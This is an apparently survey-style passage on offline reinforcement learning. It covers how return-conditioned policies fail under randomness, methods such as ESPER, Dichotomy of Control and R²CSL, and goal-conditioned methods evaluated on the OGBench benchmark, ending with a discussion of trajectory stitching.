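The robots and Atari games of the previous section are nearly deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state almost always has the same result. A high score is therefore good evidence that the actions leading to it were good. When chance also affects the score, a high return can come from poor actions and good luck, and a policy that imitates the episode repeats the actions but can't reproduce the luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) points out that most offline benchmarks don't reveal this problem because they involve so little chance, whereas driving and conversation involve a great deal.

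### Two one-step problems

Brandfonbrener and colleagues isolated the problem in single-step decisions with two actions. Their examples contain an error rate ε, set to 0.1 here.

In the gamble problem, a safe action always scores 0.9, while a gamble scores 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The recorded actors chose each action half the time. An operator who wants the best result asks for 1, the highest score in the data. Only the gamble scored 1, so the reweighting formula gives the safe action a probability of zero. The policy always gambles and averages 0.1, while the recorded actors averaged 0.5. More data would not help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. Asking for 0.9 helps, since only the safe action scores 0.9, but the operator would have to know that this is the best achievable average.

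In the rare-action problem, both actions pay either 1 or 0. The good action pays 1 with probability 0.9, but the recorded actors took it only 10% of the time. The poor action pays 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90% of the data. Out of 100 episodes, about 9 successes come from each action, so a request for 1 gives the good action a probability of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5.$$

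The policy earns 0.5 where 0.9 was possible. Asking for a different score doesn't help, because the only other score in the data is 0, and asking for that makes the policy choose the poor action about 99% of the time.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that a high request favours actions whose returns have a high upper tail, which need not be the actions with a high average. The luck can also come from another player. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) observes that a high return in a game may only reflect a weak opponent. An earlier method, the Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer, labels the data with the expected return against the worst-case opponent, but those labels are accurate only if the game itself has no randomness.

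### A guarantee and its three conditions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved how far return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) can fall short of a request. Suppose that an episode lasts H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Write f(s) for the return-to-go requested in state s, s₁ for the initial state, and J(π_f) for the average return that the policy then obtains. The theorem has three assumptions:

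- **Return coverage.** From every initial state, at least a share α_f of the recorded behaviour earned exactly the requested return.
- **Near determinism.** Each action in each state has one usual reward and next state, and something else happens with probability at most ε. The initial state can still be random.
- **Consistent targets.** The request falls by each reward received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r. The Decision Transformer's subtraction ensures this.

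Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2.$$

The left side is the average shortfall. On the right, ε multiplies every term, so the shortfall disappears in a deterministic environment. The term 1/α_f grows as the requested return becomes rarer, because luck can then account for a larger share of the episodes that reached it. The factor H² appears because a chance event can occur at any of H steps and each one can lower the return by up to H points.

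The one-step problems show how the bound behaves. In the last row of the table, the good action still makes up 10% of the data, but the error rate drops to 0.01.

| Problem | Request | Share of data with that return | Obtained | Best possible | Shortfall | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Gamble | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Rare action | 1 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
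| Rare action, ε = 0.01 | 1 | 0.108 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

A bound of 2.20 guarantees nothing here, because the shortfall can't exceed 1. In the last row, the good action is as rare as before, but the policy now chooses it 92% of the time. Rarity was harmful earlier only because luck produced the requested score as often as good choices did.

The guarantee requires far less randomness in long tasks. For a robot task of 1,000 steps in which half the recorded episodes earned the requested return, the theorem guarantees a shortfall under 100 points only if ε is below 1 in 40,000. The theorem also limits only the shortfall, so a policy asked for a return of 40 could earn 80 without violating it. Methods that learn values don't need a nearly deterministic environment or advance knowledge of the right score to request.

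### Requests that match the objective

The two problems fail in different ways. The request for 1 made the gamble policy worse than its data, from 0.5 down to 0.1. In the rare-action problem it raised the average from 0.18 to 0.5 and then stopped short. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains why. Russo studies policies that imitate the actions taken in successful episodes. If "success" is the quantity the operator wants to maximise, exact imitation of this kind never lowers the success rate. The relative improvement from a state is at least

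$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2,$$

where a varies as it does in the data and Q is the chance of success after each action. Russo calls this the action-influence. For a single step, the improvement equals it exactly. In the rare-action problem the success rates have a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.24, which gives 1.78, and the rise from 0.18 to 0.5 is indeed an increase of 178%.

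When actions have similar success rates, imitating only the successes hardly changes the policy. Russo's example has two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action.

The gamble problem violates Russo's condition, because when the request is for exactly 1, a score of 0.9 counts as a failure. Russo gives a labelling that keeps the original objective. It scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, and marks an episode with return Y as a success with probability Y. The safe action then succeeds 90% of the time and the gamble 10%. Imitating the successes selects the safe action 90% of the time and gives an average return of 0.82. With this labelling, the operator can ask only for success, not for a particular score.

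A stricter definition of success can still help, up to a point. Russo simulated a choice among 100 actions. Of these, 99 had an average reward of 0.5 but often gave rewards close to 0 or 1, while the remaining action reliably gave about 0.9. As the threshold for success rose, performance was at first much better than with the faithful labelling, because the reliable action exceeded the threshold much more often than the others. At very high thresholds, the volatile actions exceeded it more often, and the policy performed worse than the data.

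### Repeating the procedure

Suppose the operator deploys the rare-action policy, records new episodes and trains on the successes again. The good action now makes up half the data, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and another round raises it to about 0.99. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems with finitely many states and actions, repeated conditioning on a single objective converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes took. In one-step problems, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. An offline agent gets only one round because it can't collect new episodes.

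Repeated retraining does not always help an agent that takes different commands. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of upside-down reinforcement learning that repeatedly retrains the agent on its own relabelled episodes. It gives an example with one step, two goals and two actions. At a noise setting of 0.6, each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40% of the time. The best policy always takes the action that matches the commanded goal and succeeds 60% of the time.

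Relabelling pools the episodes recorded under both commands, and in the pool the two actions are equally common. The retrained policy therefore takes the matching action with a probability of only 0.6, and its success rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52.$$

This happens even if training starts from the best policy, and further rounds change nothing. Choosing at random would succeed half the time, so the agent gets only a fifth of the advantage over random choice that following the command could have given it. "Diverge" in the title means that the agent fails to converge to the best policy, though in this example it does converge to a worse one.

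Štrupl and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs whenever two goals call for different last actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. To be almost always right about either goal, the agent would need pooled data made up almost entirely of that goal's action, which is impossible for both goals at once. Brun and Sun's result avoids this failure because it has only one objective, so no data from other commands could dilute the data for that objective.

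This result mattered in practice because Ghosh and colleagues had shown that their goal-reaching method optimises a lower bound on success, which raised hopes that it would converge in any environment. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, later found some reasons for the method's practical success. In finite environments close enough to deterministic, the method comes close to the best possible success rate after any finite number of rounds, provided it already does so in the deterministic case. They also found random environments in which a tiny change in the transition probabilities causes a large jump in performance.

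### Rare data without any luck

When ε = 0, Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem guarantees no shortfall, but it assumes unlimited data. They built a deterministic example in which the data needed grows exponentially with the task's length.

The agent first chooses between two branches. In the good branch, one action gives 1 point per step, but the recorded actors took it only 10% of the time, and after any other action they scored no more points. In the poor branch, the scoring action gives half a point, and the actors took it 50% of the time. Scoring k points in the good branch takes k scoring actions in a row, with a probability proportional to 0.1^k. In the poor branch it takes 2k of them, with a probability proportional to 0.5^{2k}, or 0.25^k. A score of 3 points is therefore about 16 times more likely in the poor branch, apart from a constant factor, so a policy asked for 3 points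 usually goes there.

The same is true of every whole number of points that both branches can yield. Only a request above H/2 rules out the poor branch, which can never yield that many. In a 20-step task, fewer than one recorded episode in 10 billion scores that high, and every two additional steps multiply the data needed by ten. Asking for 0 also tends to select the good branch, because most recorded episodes there scored 0, but the policy then scores 0 too.

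A value-based method needs examples of single steps, which are plentiful. In 1,000 episodes, about 500 actors enter the good branch and about 50 of them take the rewarded action at least once. The method can learn from these that the action earns a point and leaves the agent where it can collect another. RCSL attaches one score to a whole trajectory, so it needs an actor who made every good choice in the same episode.

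Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same weakness in neural networks that steered a point across a plane towards a central goal. The data came from a random walk that drifted to the top right. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, the return-conditioned policies did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning. They struggled when only reaching the goal gave a reward. In the hardest version, each step in a ring around the goal carried a one-point penalty, so even trajectories that reached the goal usually had a negative return. The return-conditioned policies never achieved a positive return, while value-based learning could still find the goal.

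Sparse data can also favour return conditioning. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the Decision Transformer beat the value-based methods when trained on only 25 human demonstrations, which covered few states but contained good scores. The value-based methods improved when trained on 5,000 expert trajectories.

### Taking chance out of the signal

Paster and colleagues looked for signals that an imitating policy can reliably fulfil. They proved that a goal z is achievable every time exactly when

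$$P(s_t \mid \text{history}) = P(s_t \mid \text{history}, z)$$

at every step, where the history includes the latest action. Knowing the goal must not help anyone predict what the environment will do next. A return of 1 in the gamble problem fails this test, since it reveals that the gamble paid off. "The actor chose the safe action" passes.

Their method, ESPER, trains such a signal in three stages:

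1. A network assigns each trajectory to a cluster. One part of its loss rewards clusters that help predict the actor's actions. Another penalises clusters that help a second network predict the next state. Without the first part, the network could put every trajectory in one cluster.
2. A model estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A policy learns to imitate the actions given the state and that average return.

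A lucky win and an unlucky loss from the same behaviour should now get the same label. Paster and colleagues tested the method on a three-action gambling task, on Connect Four and on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to place a piece in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and one of the recorded policies always played there. The best possible average is at most 1 on each task.

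| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is uncertain, because the paper's text gives its best average return as 0.2. The evidence on control is clearer. In the game 2048, operators could set ESPER's target win rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%, and the actual rate came close to the target. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million frames brought ESPER closer to its targets but made no difference to the return-conditioned policy.

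ESPER depends on a good model of the environment. If the second network predicts poorly, it cannot detect luck in the clusters, so training does not remove it. Training two networks against each other is also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Yang and colleagues object that ESPER checks for luck in the next state but not in the reward, where the luck lies in both one-step problems above. They also object that it gives two different behaviours the same label if they have the same average return. If drivers who pass an obstacle on the left and on the right both average 50, a request for 50 mixes the two behaviours.

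Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions the policy on a learned code z that summarises the rest of the episode. Training imitates the recorded actions under the constraints

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \text{history}, s_t, a_t) = 0.$$

MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. The code z can record what the actor did but not the chance outcomes. In practice, a second network is trained to use z to distinguish the actual reward and next state from randomly drawn ones, and the training loss penalises any z that helps it do so.

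At deployment, the program samples many codes, estimates each one's average return and uses the code with the highest estimate. In the rare-action problem, one code can represent the good action and another the poor one, with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1. Yang and colleagues ran this test with 1,000 samples and error rates from 0.1 to 0.5. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result throughout, while the return-conditioned policy did not favor either action.

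Another test used FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid of ice and sometimes slips sideways. When 30% of the actions in the data were random, Dichotomy of Control performed much like the Decision Transformer. At 70%, Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy, while the Decision Transformer did little better than plain behavior cloning.

Yang and colleagues prove that, for any code found in the data, the policy's true average return equals the estimate. The proof assumes that the constraints hold exactly, the recorded transitions match the real environment, and training leaves no error. Because the result isn't limited to the code with the highest estimate, an operator who wanted an average return of 40 could in principle choose a code with that estimate, though the researchers tested only the pursuit of high returns. They acknowledge that the method doesn't solve stitching,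 so it still needs complete good trajectories.

### Asking for the best recorded score at every step

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, tackled that need by dropping the assumption of consistent targets. Their method, R²CSL, ignores what remains of the original request. At each step it asks for the highest return-to-go that any recorded actor obtained from the current state:

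$$f^*(s,h) = \max\{\text{recorded return-to-go from } s \text{ at step } h\}.$$

If subtracting the rewards earned so far would leave a target of 60, but another actor once earned 75 from the same state, the program asks for 75. This allows stitching, which means combining parts of different trajectories. Liu and colleagues state a theorem that the resulting policy is at least as good as any return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) policy with consistent targets. A version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support.

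The theorem appears to need a deterministic environment. The gamble problem is a counterexample if the randomness is moved from the reward to the next state to fit the paper's setting. The best recorded return is 1, so R²CSL would gamble and earn 0.1 on average, while an ordinary request for 0.9 earns 0.9. Liu and colleagues also analyse random environments, but there they bound the distance between the learned policy and the ideal R²CSL policy, which gambles in this problem.

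R²CSL still assumes return coverage, which means the best return-to-go must be reasonably common from each state. In the 20-step example with two branches, the best score among 1,000 episodes would typically be 2 or 3 points on the good branch and about 4.5 on the poor one. R²CSL would therefore condition on 4.5 and take the poor branch.

In larger problems a network has to estimate the highest return, and Liu and colleagues compared two ways to train it. Expectile regression, the asymmetric squared error used in implicit Q-learning, can produce a value that falls between recorded returns and matches none of them. Quantile regression penalises absolute errors instead. They proved that quantile regression finds the exact maximum given enough data, a deterministic environment and a high enough quantile. In a maze where 10% of the recorded trajectories reached the goal, a quantile of 0.95 worked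 and 0.85 failed. When only 1% reached it, the quantile had to be raised to 0.99.

In R²CSL, as in QT, the program rather than the operator chooses which return to request. R²CSL with quantile regression scored a total of 601.9 on the nine D4RL robot data sets, while RvS, the small return-conditioned network it builds on, scored 523.7 with the best of three fixed targets. The gain was smaller with a Decision Transformer as the base, from 672.6 to about 688. On two medium-sized AntMaze data sets, which depend heavily on stitching, R²CSL scored 0.4 and 0.5 out of 100, hardly better than RvS.

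## OGBench: sending one policy to many goals

A goal state specifies where things should end up, such as the robot at the far end of the maze or the cube in the drawer. This is closer to how people give instructions than a target score, which specifies how well an agent should do. Park, Frans and colleagues introduced the main benchmark for policies that take such goals in *OGBench* (2025). Its 85 data sets come from eight types of simulated environment and include no rewards. Any state can be a goal, and the agent should learn to reach it from any other state in the fewest steps.

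### Tasks and recordings

Four of the environment types test movement. In PointMaze, AntMaze and HumanoidMaze, a point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid each have to cross a maze. The mazes come in medium, large and giant sizes, and the longest routes take the humanoid about 3,000 steps. Another maze contains teleporters that send the robot at random to one of three exits, one of which is a dead end. In AntSoccer, the four-legged robot dribbles a ball to a given place.

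Three more types use a robot arm. In Cube, the arm rearranges one to four cubes. Scene has a cube, a drawer, a window and two buttons that lock or unlock the drawer and window, and its longest task takes eight operations in the right order. Puzzle is a physical version of the game Lights Out, in which pressing a button flips the colour of that button and its neighbours. The largest grid has about 16.8 million configurations, and its hardest goal takes 24 presses. In the last type, Powderworld, the agent draws a target picture with materials such as sand and fire, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

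The recordings differ in what they demand of a learning method:

| Recordings | Content | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | A noisy expert walks to random places in a maze | Long routes |
| Stitch | The same, in pieces at most four maze cells long | Joining up to eight pieces |
| Explore | A robot changes direction at random every 10 steps | Very poor behaviour |
| Play | A scripted arm handles random objects | New combinations of familiar operations |
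| Noisy | The same, with larger and less regular errors | Imprecise behaviour, but more varied states |

Each task has five pairs of start and goal states, and its score is the average success rate over all five. The score partly measures control, because a policy that ignored the goal could hardly reach five different ones. But the average doesn't show how success is distributed across the goals, so a score of 20% may mean that the agent always reaches one goal and never reaches the other four.

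### Six ways to learn to reach a goal

Park and colleagues compared six methods. The simplest is goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC), which learns no value function.

Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning (GCIQL) assigns a reward of −1 to every step until the agent reaches the goal. Ignoring discounting, the value V(s, g) is minus the number of steps left to the goal. GCIQL learns V and Q as implicit Q-learning does, with the goal as an extra input. A variant, GCIVL, drops the Q-function and trains V directly on −1 + γV(s′, g), with the same asymmetric penalty. This is simpler, but it brings back the bias towards lucky transitions that the separate Q-function is meant to prevent.

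Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) learns a distance d(s, g), the number of steps from s to g. The design of its network guarantees the triangle inequality,

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g),$$

which means that a detour through w can't be shorter than the best direct route. Training then makes the average distance between random pairs of states as large as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded step close to 1. Suppose one trajectory contains a step from the hall to the corridor and another contains a step from the corridor to the library. Each step has length 1, so the triangle inequality limits the distance from hall to library to 2. Training pushes it up to that limit, and 2 is the length of the shortest route in the data, although nobody walked all of it. The "quasi" means that the distance may differ by direction, since jumping off a ledge takes fewer steps than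 climbing back up. To choose actions, QRL also learns to predict where each one leads, and it favours those that end closer to the goal.

Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) trains a network to distinguish states that came after a recorded action from states picked at random. With unlimited data, the network's score for a goal converges to

$$f(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)},$$

where p(g | s, a) measures how often g follows the action, with more weight on the near future. For a given state and goal, this ranks actions in the same order as the ratio in the Bayes formula for GCBC. But CRL trains its policy towards the highest-scoring action, with an imitation term that keeps it near the data, whereas GCBC only reweights the recorded actions. In the earlier example of walkers leaving a hall, a policy that simply maximised the contrastive score would always go west, which raises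 the success rate from GCBC's 40% to 60%. The score still reflects what the recorded actors did next, so it can't recognise a better route that none of them completed.

Hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL) addresses the difficulty of judging single steps towards a distant goal. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a goal 500 steps away, the value is about −99, and moving one step closer raises it by only 0.007. A small error in the estimated value can hide that difference. Moving 25 steps closer raises the value by 0.19, which is easier to detect. If the goal is only 25 steps away, a single step raises the value by 0.79.

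HIQL therefore trains one value function, as GCIVL does, and extracts two policies from it. The high-level policy proposes a subgoal k steps ahead, and the low-level policy chooses actions to reach that subgoal. Both imitate the recordings with the exponential weights of advantage-weighted regression:

$$\text{high level: } e^{\alpha[V(s_{t+k},\,g)-V(s_t,\,g)]}, \qquad \text{low level: } e^{\alpha[V(s_{t+1},\,s_{t+k})-V(s_t,\,s_{t+k})]}.$$

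Here α sets how strongly the policies favour better choices. The high-level policy compares states far enough apart to have clearly different values, and the low-level policy only handles nearby targets.

### Which method wins where

The table gives success rates in percent for a selection of tasks. The agent receives exact positions and angles unless the row mentions images.

| Task | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
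|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze large, navigate | 29 | 45 | 34 | 86 | 39 | 58 |
| AntMaze large, navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| AntMaze large, stitch | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| AntMaze teleport, navigate | 26 | 39 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| AntMaze giant, navigate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| HumanoidMaze giant, navigate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| One cube, play | 6 | 53 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
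| One cube, play, from images | 5 | 60 | 30 | 41 | 31 | 89 |
| Three cubes, play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Scene, play | 5 | 42 | 51 | 5 | 19 | 38 |
| Puzzle 3×3, play | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Puzzle 4×6, play | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Powderworld easy, from images | 0 | 99 | 93 | 12 | 22 | 33 |

HIQL is the strongest method in most mazes, and its lead over CRL grows from 8 points in the large AntMaze to 49 in the giant one. GCIQL does best with the robot arm when it receives exact positions, and GCIVL does best at drawing. QRL clearly leads only in PointMaze. HIQL does far better with one cube when it works from images. Park and colleagues suspect its subgoal representation is the reason, because only the image version also trains that representation through the low-level policy.

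The teleporters test whether a method overvalues actions that succeeded by luck, as the gamble problem did for return conditioning. HIQL's success rate falls from 91% in the ordinary large maze to 42% in the teleport maze of the same size, and QRL's falls from 75% to 35%. CRL's falls less, from 83% to 53%. Park and colleagues attribute this to the optimism of methods that learn only a value function, which treat a lucky teleport as repeatable. That can't be the whole explanation, because GCIVL has the same bias and its success rate rises from 16% to 39%.

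The choice of test goals also affects the ranking. In the older D4RL version of the large AntMaze, which has a single goal, GCIQL succeeded 64% of the time and QRL 37%. With OGBench's five goals in the same maze, GCIQL succeeded 34% of the time and QRL 75%. The two benchmarks also use different recordings, but results for one goal are a poor guide to how well an operator could send the robot to others.

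Varied data mattered more than expert data. Park and colleagues varied the random error in the scripted arm's movements and retrained GCIQL on the one-cube task. The policy succeeded 99% of the time when the data had a suitable amount of error, but only 6% of the time when the demonstrations were perfect. A perfect demonstrator visits few states and makes no mistakes, so the recordings contain little about how to recover from one.

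### Better estimates of distance

Two points on either side of a maze wall have similar coordinates but may be hundreds of steps apart. In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) plotted the values that GCIVL and QRL had learned. Near the goal, GCIVL wrongly gave high values to points on the far side of walls, while QRL's values followed the corridors. To find out why, they swapped the two methods' networks. GCIVL made this error much less with QRL's network, but QRL failed to learn usable values with an ordinary one. QRL's advantage in mazes therefore came from its network. With the robot arm, QRL scored close to zero with either network, so its training objective was the weak point there.

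Kang and colleagues kept GCIVL's training objective and designed a new network, which converts the state and the goal into points in a learned space:

$$V(s,g) = -\lVert \varphi_S(s) - \varphi_G(g) \rVert.$$

Training can place the two sides of a wall far apart in this space. The separate conversions for states and goals also let the value depend on the direction of travel. Combined with subgoals and a penalty on sudden jumps in value, this network gave the best result on 20 of the 22 OGBench data sets tested.

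Errors also build up along a route. An ordinary value function estimates a long distance from a slightly shorter one, which in turn depends on another estimate. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, shortened this chain with a method called DCRL. They define the value as γ raised to the number of steps, so the values of two halves of a route multiply:

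$$V(s,g) = V(s,w)\,V(w,g).$$

DCRL repeatedly halves a recorded stretch until it reaches single steps, whose value is γ. It trains on the shortest pieces first and works up to the longest. For a stretch of 1,024 steps, the final estimate depends on 10 rounds of estimates for shorter pieces, whereas updating one step at a time can create a chain of more than 1,000.

The product gives the length of the route that someone took, which may not be the shortest. A second loss therefore passes values between trajectories and favours shorter routes. Across ten tasks, average success fell from 68% to 39% without the repeated halving and to 45% without the second loss. When Jeon and Lee changed the order to train on the long pieces first, success in the giant HumanoidMaze fell from 93% to 18%.

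That 93% is far above the 12% in the table, but DCRL learned from a much larger data set, with a billion recorded steps. HIQL reached 25% on the same data. DCRL also solved the 4×6 puzzle in 87% of attempts, compared with 55% for the best earlier method. Imitation scored 0% or 1% on all five of the hardest tasks, even with the larger data set. With four cubes, DCRL scored 37%, compared with 74% for SHARSA, a method that uses subgoals. With eight cubes, DCRL scored 5% and SHARSA 15%. DCRL also assumes that actions have predictable results, because when chance is involved, the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

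### Choosing the next move

Even a good estimate of distance doesn't settle which action to take. To move a cube, a robot arm first has to reach for it, which may mean moving away from the cube's destination. *Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions two methods chose at this moment. The subgoals of OTA, a relative of HIQL that treats several steps as one when it learns values, pointed to the destination, while those of the paper's own method, DAF, pointed to the cube.

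DAF writes the value as a product of two learned vectors, V(s, g) = ψ(s)·φ(g), so the value rises fastest when ψ(s) moves in the direction of φ(g). Another network predicts u(s, a), the discounted change in ψ that an action causes, and DAF scores the action by u(s, a)·φ(g). The low-level policy imitates high-scoring actions more strongly. When Zemtsov and colleagues kept the vectors and the subgoals but chose actions in the conventional way, average success fell by 45 percentage points.

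Choi, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, identified another weakness in HIQL. Its low-level policy receives only the subgoal, so a bad subgoal leads to bad actions. On the one-cube task with noisy recordings, HIQL succeeded 41% of the time, while GCIQL, which always receives the final goal, reached 99%. Their method, CoGHP, uses one network for both levels. It takes the state and the final goal, generates a chain of subgoals from the farthest to the nearest, and then outputs an action. Each output depends on the earlier ones and on the final goal. CoGHP reached 97% on the same task.

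The table compares both methods with the best of the original six, again in percent. A dash marks a combination not in the paper's main comparison.

| Task | Best of the six | CoGHP | DAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze giant, navigate | 65 | 78 | – |
| Scene, play | 51 | 78 | 81 |
| Two cubes, noisy | 23 | 54 | 33 |
| Three cubes, noisy | 9 | 42 | 23 |
| Three cubes, play | 4 | – | 17 |

The chain of subgoals explains only part of CoGHP's improvement. Two subgoals worked best in the giant AntMaze, but one worked best in the two-cube and Scene tasks, and HIQL also uses one. The gains on those tasks more likely come from giving the action output access to the final goal and from the type of network. When Choi and colleagues replaced the network with a transformer, success with three cubes fell from 42% to 2%.

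Small differences between papers' results mean little. Choi and colleagues measured 20% for OTA on the Scene task, whereas Zemtsov and colleagues measured 34%. Some gains also come from simpler changes, such as training on short sequences of actions, for which *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) reports an average improvement of 32% over plain CRL across 21 environments.

### Retraining for the goal at hand

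All these policies keep the same weights once training ends. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* describes a method, GC-TTT, that briefly retrains the policy during the episode. It uses only the original recordings and repeats four steps:

1. The program finds recorded stretches of behaviour that start close to the agent's current state.
2. It estimates how well each stretch serves the operator's goal, by adding the rewards along the stretch to the learned value of its last state, and keeps the best ones.
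3. It trains the policy on those stretches for a small number of updates, with the operator's goal as the input.
4. The agent acts for a set number of steps, and then the program restores the original weights.

Across seven data sets, retraining raised the average success rate of GCBC from 22% to 56% and that of GCIQL from 39% to 61%. SAW, a stronger method that uses subgoals only during training, improved from 87% to 91%. The largest gain was in the medium PointMaze with navigate recordings, where GCBC rose from 5% to 78%. The recordings already contained what the policy needed to reach these goals, but one network had not fit all the goals at once. Retraining made almost no difference on the one-cube task, where GCBC went from 5% to 8%.

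Both selection criteria were necessary. Retraining GCIQL on random recordings had no useful effect, and choosing them only for closeness or only for quality helped a little. Retraining slows the policy. An episode of 1,000 steps takes about 70 seconds, or a little over 10 decisions per second, compared with about 190 for the original policy. Larger networks that used the same amount of computation gave no significant improvement. Retraining also makes a policy harder to check in advance, because the weights that control the robot depend on where it is and what the operator has requested.

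### What a goal state leaves open

A goal state describes only the end of an episode, so the operator can't use it to rule out a corridor, ask for a slow approach or say whether a risky teleporter is acceptable. The training objective determines these choices by favoring the fewest steps. The operator could influence the route by sending a series of nearby goals, but would then have to plan it. The agent also doesn't have to stay at the goal. OGBench ends the episode on arrival, so a robot that runs through the goal at full speed succeeds.

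A goal given as a full state rules out only some side effects. It specifies the final position of every object in the simulation, so a goal that puts a cube on the table can also require a closed drawer. But it doesn't restrict what the agent does along the way if the agent restores everything by the end, and it can't cover anything the state leaves out, such as wear on the motors.

A full goal state also specifies more than most operators care about. To send the humanoid to a place in the maze, they have to supply all 69 numbers that describe its state, although the test checks only its location. With the robot arm, the arm's final pose and the cubes' orientations don't count toward success. The success rates therefore don't measure how closely the agent matches the rest of the requested state. OGBench offers versions of its tasks in which the goal contains only the details that the test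 checks, such as the humanoid's two coordinates.

In the 4×4 puzzle, some goal patterns can't be reached from the starting pattern by any sequence of presses, and an operator can't easily recognise them. Park and colleagues made sure every test goal was solvable, so their results don't show what a policy does when given a goal it can't reach.

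## Goals never seen together with the starting state

A data set can contain many trajectories that start where the robot is now and many that end at the requested goal, but none that do both. This is why goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) almost always failed in OGBench's large AntMaze when the data contained only short trajectories. To reach most goals in that maze, a policy has to stitch several of them together.

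Researchers use "stitching" loosely. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, list three abilities it can refer to: finding a good route that few actors took, evaluating and repeatedly improving policies that nobody followed, and connecting a start to a goal that never appears in the same trajectory. They study the third, which they call combinatorial generalisation. More data can't replace this ability, because if no actor would ever travel from the start to the goal, even unlimited data won't contain a trajectory that does.

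### From A to C by way of B

Suppose 100 recorded trips start at A. In 50 of them, the actor goes right and ends at B. In the other 50, the actor goes left into a dead end and stands still. A further 50 trips start at B and go straight on to C. An operator now puts the robot at A and asks it to reach C.

Hindsight relabelling produces these training examples:

| Place | Request | Action |
|---|---|---|
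| A | B | Right |
| A | Dead end | Left |
| B | C | Straight on |

None of the 100 actors who left A reached C, so no row combines A with C, and the reweighting formula for conditioned policies gives zero divided by zero. The training loss is the same whether the network outputs "right" or "left" for this combination, so its output depends on how it happens to generalise from the other rows.

A value function can fill the gap. If every step costs one point and there is no discounting, the trips from B give V(B, C) = −1. The step from A to B then has the target

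$$-1 + V(B, C) = -2.$$

The value of the dead end keeps falling because the actors there stand still and never get closer to C, so going right has the higher value. This is temporal-difference learning, in which the estimate for one state depends on the estimate for the next. Monte Carlo learning uses only what followed in the same trajectory, so it has no example that links A to C.

Temporal-difference learning also needs some training goals from other trajectories, because the program has to use C as the goal while it trains on a trip that ended at B. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Swapped goal-conditioned offline reinforcement learning*, pair recorded behaviour with random goals from elsewhere in the data. They call a place like B a "hub state", through which values pass back to all the trajectories that meet there.

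Ghugare and colleagues define the problem with a merged policy. Let h stand for the hidden circumstances that made one group of actors behave differently from another, such as their errands. The merged policy averages over them in each state:

$$\beta(a|s) = \sum_h P(h|s)\,\beta_h(a|s).$$

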